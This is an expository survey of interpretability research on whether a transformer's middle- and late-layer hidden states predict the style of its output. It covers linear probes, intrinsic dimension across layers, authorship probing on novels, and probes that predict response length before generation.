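# Whether hidden states in the middle and late layers of a transformer predict the style of its output

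## Hidden states, probes and what counts as output style

Almost every current large language model is a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of similar layers. It writes text one small piece at a time, and before it writes the first piece of an answer, it passes the whole prompt through the stack. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of the prompt. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers on hidden states to find out what information they contain. Some now ask whether the hidden states in the middle and late layers predict the style of the coming answer, such as whether it will run long, sound formal, take on a persona or hedge its claims. Whether they do depends a good deal on the definitions of "predict" and "style", which differ between published studies.

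### From a prompt to the first word

A tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, which are common strings of characters. In the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", each word probably gets one token and the question mark another. Rarer words break into several tokens. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). For a chat model, a template also wraps the question in markers, so the last token of the prompt usually belongs to the template.

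The model then looks up a vector for each token, which it learned in training. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, that vector has 2,048 entries, according to Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. What follows is a running sum, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out layer by layer. In simplified notation, if x is a token's vector as it enters a layer, the layer computes

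m = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x′ = m + FeedForward(m)

and passes x′ on. The attention step brings in information from the token's own position and from earlier ones, never from later ones. The feed-forward step works on one token's vector alone. Both add to the vector instead of replacing it, which is why many papers call the running vector the "residual stream". *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) treats residual stream and hidden state as the same object, and the usage here is the same: a hidden state is the vector a transformer holds for one token after a given layer.

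After the last layer, a matrix turns the final token's vector into one score for each entry in the model's vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose "The" has the highest probability and the model picks it. The model then adds "The" to the end of the text and computes the next token from the longer text.

Just before "The" appears, the last prompt position has one vector per layer. Qwen3-1.7B has 29 vectors there, including one from before the first layer. Because models differ in their number of layers, comparisons use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total, so layer 14 of 28 is at 0.5. The geometry of hidden states means the distances and angles between the vectors from many prompts, the clusters they form and the number of dimensions they fill. Kazei points out that the standard software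 rescales the last layer's vector before storing it but stores most of the others raw, so a sudden change in vector length at the final layer can come from the software.

### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes frozen hidden states as input and learns to predict a label. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The commonest form today, as *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes it, is logistic regression:

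P(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and y is the label, say 1 for a formal reply and 0 for a casual one. The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The constant b is added to this sum, and sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The vector w defines a direction, and the probe classifies hidden states by how far they lie along it.

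The difference-of-means direction requires no training. It is the mean hidden state of one class minus the mean hidden state of the other: w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) turns this direction into a classifier by putting the boundary halfway between the two class means.

The two methods can disagree, as four points in two dimensions show. Suppose formality moves a hidden state horizontally, by +2 for formal replies and −2 for casual ones, and topic moves it diagonally, by (1, 1) for one topic and (−1, −1) for another. Two formal and two casual replies then land on the first four points below.

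| Hidden state (x, y) | Reply | Difference-of-means score: x | Logistic score: x − y | Logistic P(formal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | formal | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (1, −1) | formal | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (−1, 1) | casual | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (−3, −1) | casual | −3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (1, 3), new | casual | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |

The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference is (4, 0). Dividing by 4 gives (1, 0), so each point's score is its x coordinate. Logistic regression finds the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which here is (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the difference of means. Both methods classify all four training points correctly. The fifth point is a casual reply on a topic whose effect is three times as strong, and the difference of means misclassifies it as formal.

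*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a similar diagram to make the opposite criticism. Applied to formality, the argument is that logistic regression classifies well because its direction tilts away from the topic direction, but the tilted direction no longer represents formality. In the paper's experiments on true and false statements, difference-of-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression and found directions with more influence on the model's output.

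The subtraction isolates formality in the toy case only because each class has the same mix of topics. If the classes contained only (3, 1) and (−3, −1), the difference would be (6, 2), which includes topic as well as formality. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that paired examples guard against this because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out. In a real model, a probe's direction can be far from the difference of the class means. Kazei trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to separate upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and its direction was 63 degrees from the difference of the class means, which also included subject matter and dates.

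Some studies use small neural networks as probes instead of linear models. Accuracy can be misleading when positive cases are rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), only 17% of cases for one model were positive on average, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time. That study instead reports AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses at random.

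### What counts as style

Research on text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning, has already had to distinguish style from content. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a survey, defines content as the subject matter or argument and style as the way the author describes it. In practice, researchers mostly treat as style whatever attributes are labelled in the available datasets. Sentiment is a popular choice, but the survey acknowledges that its status as style is debatable, because turning a bad review into a good one changes what the review claims. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), a later overview, adds that style extends beyond the sentence to the organisation of paragraphs and the words that connect them.

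For work on hidden states, it is more useful to define output style more narrowly, as measurable features of how a response is written, apart from what it says. The simplest is length, counted in tokens. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of French users' votes between chatbot answers, counts tokens along with headers, list items, bold text, code blocks and emoji. It also notes that length may not be a pure measure of style, because a longer answer may be more complete. A probe that predicts length could therefore be picking up how much there is to explain.

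Formality can be scored in several ways. *It's How You Ask* (2026) uses a ratio of noun-like to verb-like constructions, while *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) counts six features, including contractions, passive verbs and abstract nouns ending in "-tion" or "-ment". For hedging, *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) counts words such as "may" and "possibly". Counting hedge words cannot distinguish possibility ("it may rain") from permission ("you may sit down"), but it does pick up real differences. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), the answers of all three language models contained significantly more hedge words than those of human therapists.

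Persona and tone are hard to count, so researchers usually use a second language model as a judge. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the judge gives a score from 0 to 100 between two opposite traits. It is unclear how reliable such scores are. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between its judge and three human experts over 200 responses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations on single responses from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Both studies chose their samples to cover a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation, so sampling alone probably does not explain the gap. It may matter more that *PERSONA* studies how to push models towards a trait, since a deliberately strengthened trait is easier to spot. A probe trained on a judge's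 scores also learns the judge's errors, which look large for deference.

Style carries information of its own. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the words of each response with "xxx" and kept only the formatting marks, such as bold, headers and bullet points. A classifier still identified which chat model wrote a response 73.1% of the time.

Many of the best-known probing results concern correctness, which is separate from style. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's program will pass its tests, but this doesn't measure how the program or its comments will read. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predict "answer confidence", but the label they use records whether the answer was right. Refusal is partly a matter of content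 and partly of style, because it withholds content but often uses a set phrase. Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals in Kazei's data, for example, open with some version of "As of my knowledge cutoff".

### Sounding sure and being right

Epistemic tone is how certain the wording of a response sounds. It is a feature of style, and one that people easily confuse with the model's reliability. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define it from the listener's side. Let P be a claim, U the words of the answer and C the context. Then

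verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr is the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. Asked for the 29th largest city in England, a model might answer "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The claim is the same in both, and so is its truth, but the second leaves a listener less convinced. In practice Ji and colleagues have a judge model score the wording of several sampled answers, and they average the scores.

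They compare this with semantic uncertainty, which is measured by sampling many answers to a question, grouping those that mean the same, and computing the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all name Bournemouth, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two cities, it is about 0.69. If wording reflected how much the answers vary in meaning, the two measures would rise and fall together. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third.

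Even semantic uncertainty does not measure the chance of being right. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times, or says "I don't know" ten times, has a semantic uncertainty of 0. Wrong answers can also have high token probabilities, and the most confident ones in Kazei's data averaged about 0.95 per token. The relationship between hedge words and accuracy varies too. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often answers containing a given marker of confidence were correct, and the figure shifted significantly when the questions came from a different distribution. A probe that predicts whether an answer will sound unsure is therefore predicting tone, and predicting whether the answer will be wrong requires separate correctness labels and a separate test.

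### Reading and predicting

The token at which a researcher takes the hidden state determines what a probe can show. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a state at the end of a finished response can draw on the whole response, and a probe on that state recovers the style of text the model has already processed. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses probes this way to separate rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information. A state at the end of the prompt can draw only on the prompt, so a probe that recovers the response's style from it is predicting the style of text the model has not yet produced.

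*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which is about detecting false answers, calls the state before the answer "to-be-generated" and the state after it "second-last-token". States partway through the answer mix the two cases. For example, ten words into a response, a probe for formality can rely largely on the ten words already written.

Kazei gives three reasons for choosing the last prompt token. Attention at that position has access to the whole prompt, which is also why *Structured but Silent* (2026) chooses it. A single matrix maps the last-layer state there to the scores for the first output token. And no generated words have yet entered the computation. The closeness to the first token is a problem for studying style, because a response that opens with "Sure!" reveals much of its tone immediately, and a probe that detects the coming "Sure!" is predicting only one token ahead. Dong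 and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to attributes that the first response token cannot reveal.

Formal questions may tend to get formal answers. If so, any probe that predicts output style from a prompt can succeed by detecting the prompt's style, and its score will look like evidence that the hidden states encode the style of the coming answer.

### Four claims

"Hidden states predict style" can mean any of four things, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

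1. **A probe can decode the style of text the model has already processed.** This takes labelled texts, hidden states from the end of each, and a score on texts the probe never saw in training that beats always guessing the commoner label.

2. **A probe can predict the style of a response the model has not yet written.** The researcher must save the hidden states before generation starts, let the model answer, and measure style on that answer. The prompts used for scoring must not appear in training.

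3. **The hidden state predicts style better than the prompt's text does.** Here the probe needs a rival, a classifier that gets the same prompts and no hidden states from the model. In the study of code correctness, prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.657, so guessing at 0.5 was the wrong yardstick for the probe's 0.881. Kazei subtracts the best of four text-only classifiers from the probe's accuracy at its best layer, and cautions that picking the best of 29 layers tilts the margin slightly above zero even when there is no signal. The claim also has a built-in limit. A fixed model computes the state at the end of the prompt from the prompt and nothing else, so the state cannot contain more information about the response than the prompt and the model's weights do together. A win for the probe means that the model has worked out something that the rival classifier did not, and a stronger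 rival might close the gap.

4. **The model uses the decoded feature when it writes.** No probe score can establish this. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains, the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, and a high score shows a correlation between hidden states and a property without showing that the property plays any part in the model's output. The evidence has to come from changing the hidden states during generation, by adding a direction to them (steering) or removing one (erasure), and checking whether the style of the response changes with them.

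## How geometry changes with depth, and where an author's style can be read

Suppose a researcher runs a thousand prompts through one model and saves the hidden state at the last token after every layer. Each layer has a cloud of a thousand points. In a chat model, the template usually ends every prompt with the same token, and models such as Llama and Qwen always give that token the same starting vector, so all thousand points coincide before the first layer. Attention then brings in information from the rest of each prompt, and the points move apart. By the last layer, the final matrix has to be able to turn each point into sensible scores for the next token. How the cloud changes in between gives some idea of what a probe for style could find, and at which depth.

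### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Hidden-state vectors may have 2,048 entries, but they rarely vary in 2,048 independent ways. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud of points locally. For example, a coiled cable takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance from the plug is enough to locate any point on it.

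Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Call these distances r₁ and r₂, and their ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the surrounding points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/x is (1/x)^d. In other words,

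Pr(μ > x) = x^(−d)

Half of the ratios therefore exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, about 1.41 on a plane and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. The more dimensions a cloud has, the more nearly equal the two distances become. The maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

so if the logarithms average 0.05, the dimension is 20. The derivation assumes that the density of points hardly changes between a point and its second neighbour.

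### Expansion, then compression

Most of the 2023 results come from models of proteins and images. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each sequence to get one point per protein or image. In ESM-2, a family of protein models, the dimension peaked in roughly the first third of the layers, at about 20 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half the layers, and rose again near the output. In Image GPT, which generates pictures one pixel at a time, the dimension fell from a similar peak to about 22 at 40% of the way through the layers. The two larger models had a second, shallower peak later.

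The layers with low dimension also best reflected meaning. For each protein, the researchers counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives. The share was about 0.8 on the low plateau and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. They interpret this as the network first compressing its input into an abstract description and then filling in details. Their results for text were preliminary. In Llama-2-70B, dimension had three peaks and two dips, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first dip. Sentiment is the closest thing to style in that study, though whether it counts as style is debatable.

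Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied text directly, using five language models and three datasets. They also found a phase of high dimension, but they associate it with the first full linguistic abstraction of the input. Hidden states in this phase were the first that worked well for other tasks, and states from different models predicted one another. So Cheng and colleagues find meaning at the peak in dimension, while the other study found it in the dip after the peak. The two findings may be compatible, since Cheng and colleagues' claim is about where useful states first appear, and later layers could still do better.

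*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed measurements for chat-style questions. The researchers gave Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token, the position that matters for predicting a response. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the intrinsic dimension of these states rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak near layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 for plain questions, 16.5 with five worked examples before the question, and 21 after fine-tuning on the task.

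The clusters in the cloud changed at the same depth. With worked examples in the prompt, the first half of the network had 60 to 70 clusters, close to the number of subjects. After layer 16 there were 10 to 20. Doimo and colleagues compared the early clusters with the subjects using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when clusters match a labelling no better than chance and 1 when they match it exactly. The index reached 0.82 with five examples and stayed below 0.27 with none. Part of that difference may arise because prompts on the same subject shared most of their text. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so if each question got examples from its own subject, as is usual with this test, all the five-example prompts on one subject contained the same examples.

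In the second half of the network, clusters formed around the answer letters A to D, though mainly in the fine-tuned models. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters held over 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the points in these clusters shared their cluster's most common letter. Without fine-tuning, the index for letters stayed below 0.05 in this model, but it reached 0.35 to 0.40 in the much larger Llama-3-70B when the prompt contained examples. Each answer was a single letter, which has no style, so it's unclear whether early layers generally hold the topic and late layers the answer, or what the late layers would look like for an answer several paragraphs long. The peak was also absent in Llama-2-7B.

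### Why the middle layers often do better than the last

If the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, they should be worse at representing a text as a whole. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* by taking one vector per text from each layer and using it for 32 standard classification, clustering and reranking tasks. Their models included the text-generating transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the fill-in-the-blank transformer BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer exaggerates the advantage somewhat. The tasks also use existing texts, so none of them tests whether hidden states predict the style of a model's own response.

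To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how concentrated the hidden states of a prompt are. Stack the states of its tokens into a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy is then

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If all the tokens lie along one direction, the entropy S is 0. If they are spread equally over eight directions, S is ln 8, or about 2.08. In Pythia, S dips in the middle layers, and the dip deepens as training proceeds.

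The valley in entropy at mid-depth is compatible with the peak in dimension that Doimo and colleagues found there, because the two measures describe different sets of tokens. Entropy describes the tokens within one prompt, while dimension describes the last tokens of many prompts. Tokens from the same prompt can become more alike while different prompts come to differ in more ways. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) argues more generally that layer-wise studies differ substantially in their unit of analysis, from a probe's target to the curvature of a path.

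Skean and colleagues suspect that training to predict the next piece of a sequence causes the mid-depth pattern. Four of the five image models they tested became steadily more accurate towards the last layer, and the exception, AIM, was the only one trained to predict the next patch of an image. Next-piece prediction can't be the whole explanation, because the ESM-2 protein models learn by filling in masked pieces and their last layers also lose information about meaning.

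Another approach is to count the directions in hidden-state space that matter for the model's next prediction. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) computes a matrix K = JᵀFJ at each layer. J holds the rates at which the next-token scores change with small changes in the hidden states, and F converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. Directions with large eigenvalues in K strongly affect the prediction. The effective number of these directions is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ denotes the eigenvalues of K. It equals 3 if three eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. This number grew with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions in the hidden state. In almost every layer, pushing the states along the sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than equally large pushes along the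 others.

So most directions have little effect on the next token, and a probe could find its label along one of them. Such a direction could still affect style, because later tokens can attend to the earlier hidden state. In principle, a direction with no effect on the first word of an answer could affect the tenth.

### Eliot against Woolf

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) connect this geometry to literary style in *What's in a prompt?*. They took novels from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, converted each into tokens and cut it into chunks of a fixed length, which they varied from 4 to 128 tokens. The cuts ignore sentence boundaries, so a chunk can end on a comma or halfway through a word. They passed each chunk through the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and no training as a chat assistant, and saved the last token's hidden state after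 every layer.

The main comparison is between George Eliot's *Silas Marner* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. The researchers reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. They used 70% of the chunks for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy exceeded 90% with long enough chunks and enough layers, but was much lower with short chunks or in early layers. This is expected, because the last token's vector contains no information about the rest of the chunk until attention adds it. Three other small models, from Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and Hugging Face, showed the same pattern, as did a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model tested on Melville and Austen.

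A harder test used 13 books by seven authors. A small neural network, trained on last-layer states from chunks of 128 tokens, identified the right book 75% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. One book was in French, included because different languages are easy to tell apart, so accuracy on the 12 English books is probably a little lower.

The argument that the probe detects style depends on its mistakes. For every author with more than one book, it confused books by the same author more often than books by different authors:

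| Author | Books | Confusion with the same author | Confusion with other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melville | *Moby Dick*, *Pierre* | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Twain | *Life on the Mississippi*, *Roughing It* | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Austen | *Emma*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Sense and Sensibility* | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Woolf | *Night and Day*, *The Voyage Out* | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Hawthorne | *The House of the Seven Gables*, *The Scarlet Letter* | 45.6% | 3.3% |

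The probe may confuse books by the same author because of their subject as well as their style. Sarfati and colleagues point out that each author's books deal with different topics, which would favor style as the explanation, but the topics are often close. Austen's three novels are all about courtship among the English gentry, and Hawthorne's two are both about guilt in New England. The probe hardly mixed up Melville's two books, a whaling voyage and a family drama on land, which have little subject matter in common. Twain's books are evidence against subject as the explanation, since both are travel memoirs and the probe still separated them fairly well. With five authors, it is hard to say how much of the confusion comes from style and how much from subject.

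The signal takes up few dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a cloud spreads most, and accuracy at telling Eliot from Woolf stopped improving once the probe had about 16 of them. The intrinsic dimension of each book's cloud stayed under 20 however long the chunks were. The researchers infer that more context moves the two clouds to different places without making the shape of either more complicated. Because the probe needed only about 16 directions, the difference between the books must be among the largest in the cloud, though that would be true of a difference in subject matter too.

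### Style, vocabulary or plot

To find out whether the probe relies on syntax, the researchers shuffled the tokens within each chunk, either singly or in intact blocks of 4 or 32. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 100% for every combination of shuffles across the two books. Some combinations are not fair tests, because a probe can tell the books apart by how scrambled they are, for example when the Eliot chunks are shuffled singly and the Woolf chunks in blocks of 32. Sarfati and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that sets shuffled at different block sizes are perfectly separable. When both books were shuffled the same way, accuracy was 97% for single tokens, 95% for blocks of 4 and 92% for blocks of 32.

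So the probe did slightly better on scrambled text than on text that was mostly in order. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell these two books apart. The researchers conclude that the signature may rest on lexical content, but that includes much more than an author's taste in words. Of the 16-token samples they print from *Silas Marner*, one contains "named Silas Marner" and another "Silas's loom". The training and test chunks come from the same two books, so a probe that had learned to detect words about weavers and villages would score well without detecting anything about Eliot's style. A classifier that only counted words might do just as well, but the paper doesn't include one.

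The translation experiment supports the same conclusion. It used three French novels, Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, Hugo's *Ninety-Three* and Zola's *Germinal*, and their English translations. A probe trained to separate Flaubert from Hugo in French was 79% accurate on the French text and 82% accurate on the English. On pairs involving Zola, accuracy was 63% to 65% in either language. The direction from one author's mean hidden state to another's was also similar in the two languages. The cosine distance between the French and English directions was 0.5 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 60 to 66 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions would be very close to 90 degrees apart.

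This is striking evidence of geometry shared between languages, but it is ambiguous at best as evidence about style, because translation replaces every word the author chose and keeps the characters, places and events. Some features of style do survive translation, such as long sentences or a preference for dialogue. Still, content seems the more likely explanation when a probe transfers this well.

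In an appendix, Sarfati and colleagues address two objections, one about memorisation and one about topic. To test for memorisation, they gave base models passages from the novels and found that the models did not continue them word for word. They add that models of 1 to 10 billion parameters are unlikely to have memorised these texts, and that memorisation wouldn't necessarily separate the hidden states anyway. But the test only rules out word-for-word recall, and a model can recognise a book without being able to recite it.

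The test for topic is better designed. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write novels in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics, including guilt, sailing and marriage, and then used Llama's hidden states to tell the two models' prose apart with high accuracy. Because the models shared topics and the texts were new, neither the assigned topic nor memorisation can explain the result. This is probably the paper's best evidence that something other than subject matter can be read from hidden states.

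The test still has limits. Each model's novels had their own names, settings and plots, even within a topic, and a probe could learn these instead of style if chunks of the same novel appear in both training and testing. According to the main text, the appendix rules out vocabulary as an explanation, but the appendix contains no test that does so. A difference between two chatbots also doesn't establish what distinguishes Eliot's style from Woolf's.

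### Holding back a whole novel

Most of these doubts come from testing on the same books that supplied the training chunks. *Looking for the Inner Music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) avoids this by using three novels by each of 27 authors and holding one novel per author out of training. Hicke and Mimno worked with single sentences of 20 to 50 words. They fine-tuned the language models to write the author's name and did not train probes on frozen states. Their results therefore show what a model can learn about style from extra training, which may be more than its hidden states contained beforehand.

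The two best models, Llama-3-8B and Flan-T5 XL, named the right author more than half the time overall. On sentences from novels withheld from training, they were right roughly one time in four, about 6.5 times the 3.7% expected from guessing among 27 authors. A signal of authorship therefore carries over to an unseen book, but accuracy was considerably higher on the familiar books, and much of what identifies a passage is specific to its novel. If the same is true of hidden states, the 90% for Eliot against Woolf reflects differences between the particular novels as well as between the authors.

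Hicke and Mimno also tested the models on altered sentences from the withheld novels. Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy by an average of about 9% for Llama and 4% for Flan-T5. They suggest this effect is modest because names rarely recur from one novel to the next. Names could matter much more when training and test passages come from the same book. Removing capitals and punctuation made attribution slightly less accurate. They also masked the most common function words, such as "the" and "of", which scholars of authorship have relied on for decades. Masking the same number of random words lowered accuracy more, so rarer words are at least as useful for identifying the author.

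Shuffling the words was among the most damaging changes, and made Flan-T5 XL perform worse than a simple classifier that only counts words. Sarfati and colleagues found that word order made no difference to their probes, but the two experiments pose different problems. Hicke and Mimno trained on normal sentences and tested on scrambled ones, so some of the loss may come from testing the models on a kind of text that wasn't in their training. Word order may also matter more for recognising an author in an unfamiliar novel, where the familiar names and places are gone. Either way, a probe's success on shuffled Eliot and Woolf doesn't show that language models ignore syntax when they process style.

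Hicke and Mimno's check for memorisation is harder to dismiss than a test of recitation. They showed the untuned Llama-3-8B each sentence and asked it to guess the author. It was right for 33% of the sentences, and for 88% of those by Dickens. It also did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages, a rough measure of fame. They take this as a sign of memorised text, since they think it unlikely that an untuned model has a stylistic profile of every author. Flan-T5 XL identified the author of only one sentence in the whole set. The 1-billion-parameter Llama that Sarfati and colleagues used may well recognise less than the 8-billion-parameter one, but the general argument that models of up to 10 billion parameters won't have memorised the classics looks weak.

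An author's style combines many habits, so narrower features may be easier to interpret. Sarfati and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, who found approximately linear directions for formality and vocabulary complexity in a pretrained model. These features are closer to what a chatbot user would notice as style. They also allow paired examples with the same content, which the works of Eliot and Woolf don't provide.

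### Why there is no single best layer

The available studies don't establish a depth at which style is most readable, partly because they take hidden states from different positions and look for different things.

| Study | Hidden state | Property measured | Where it was clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues, Image GPT | average over all positions | image category | relative depth of about 0.4 |
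| Doimo and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, five examples | last prompt token | subject of the question | layer 3 or 4 of 32 |
| Doimo and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, no examples | last prompt token | subject of the question | broad plateau up to layer 13 |
| Skean and colleagues | one vector per text | average over 32 tasks | often near mid-depth |
| Sarfati and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | last token of an excerpt | which of two novels | deeper layers, given enough tokens |

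The two rows for Llama-3-8B are the most informative because they share the same model, questions and token position. Adding examples to the prompt turns a plateau reaching layer 13 into a single sharp maximum near layer 3. A researcher who had tested only one of the prompts would have reported a different depth for the same information, depending on which one they used. The depth also depends on the property being read. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites evidence that shallow layers can handle simple tasks while complex abstractions require deeper ones, so there is little reason to expect contractions and irony to be readable at the same depth.

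*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studies word meaning and treats the method of extraction as a variable. It tests whether a model's choices in word-association games reflect the arrangement of its hidden states. In one game, each of eight chat models saw a noun and picked the two most related words from 16 candidates. In the other, each model freely named five associations. The researchers used 17.5 million trials over 5,000 nouns to work out which nouns each model treats as similar, then compared this with the similarity of the nouns' hidden states at every layer. The forced choices matched the hidden states substantially better than the free associations did.

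They obtained each noun's hidden state in four ways. They averaged it over 50 natural sentences, took it from the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", and took it from the instructions of each of the two games. These methods are worth treating separately because a state from one prompt carries traces of that prompt's form and purpose, while an average over 50 sentences cancels most of what the sentences don't share. The effect on the result probably depends on how much the context has changed the token's vector by a given layer, so the best layer for the same model could differ between methods.

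Comparing hidden states involves choosing whether to subtract their mean first. Hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, which makes any two of them look alike. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the mean at each layer for this reason. Studies also differ in whether they record a state before or after the model rescales it, so "layer 16" in one paper may not correspond exactly to "layer 16" in another. For the style of a response, probes on the last prompt token and on the average over all prompt tokens could easily peak at different depths, and both results would be valid.

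### From reading an author to predicting a response

This evidence supports the weakest of the four claims set out earlier, that a probe can decode the style of text the model has already processed. But a probe can identify an author from favourite words, characters and settings as well as from style, and the highest-scoring probes were trained on other passages from the same books. Results on novels written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and on sentences from withheld novels both suggest that some style remains decodable after controlling for topic or book, although the withheld-novel result comes from fine-tuned models.

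None of these experiments measured the style of the model's output. A base model given a page of Woolf may well continue in a similar style, in which case the hidden state that identifies Woolf would also predict the style of the continuation. Testing this would require scoring the style of the continuations and holding whole books back from training.

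## Predicting features of a response before it is written

Dong and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from before the first output token to predict six traits of the finished answer, and the probes predicted all six better than guessing. Only one of the six, length, is clearly a feature of style. Other researchers have applied similar methods to formatting, stated confidence and persona. However, probes for individual words have mostly failed beyond a few tokens ahead, which limits the kind of information that hidden states could contain before the response begins.

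### Six traits and one procedure

Dong and colleagues ran each prompt through the model and saved every layer's hidden state at the position that produces the first response token. They then had the model answer greedily, always picking the most probable next token, so each prompt had exactly one response. They labeled each response with a fixed rule, such as counting its tokens, and trained a probe to predict the label from the saved state at one layer.

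The probe was a small neural network:

prediction = W₂ · max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the hidden state h into between 1 and 1,024 intermediate numbers, max(0, …) replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ combines the rest. Unlike a linear probe, this probe can learn curved boundaries between classes. The researchers trained it on 60% of the data, validated it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They used the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B.

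| Trait | Label | Sources of prompts | Layers where probes did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | middle |
| Reasoning steps | number of steps, up to 8 | GSM8K, MATH | middle |
| Character choice | which of four animals appears in a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | later |
| Multiple-choice answer | option A to E | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | later |
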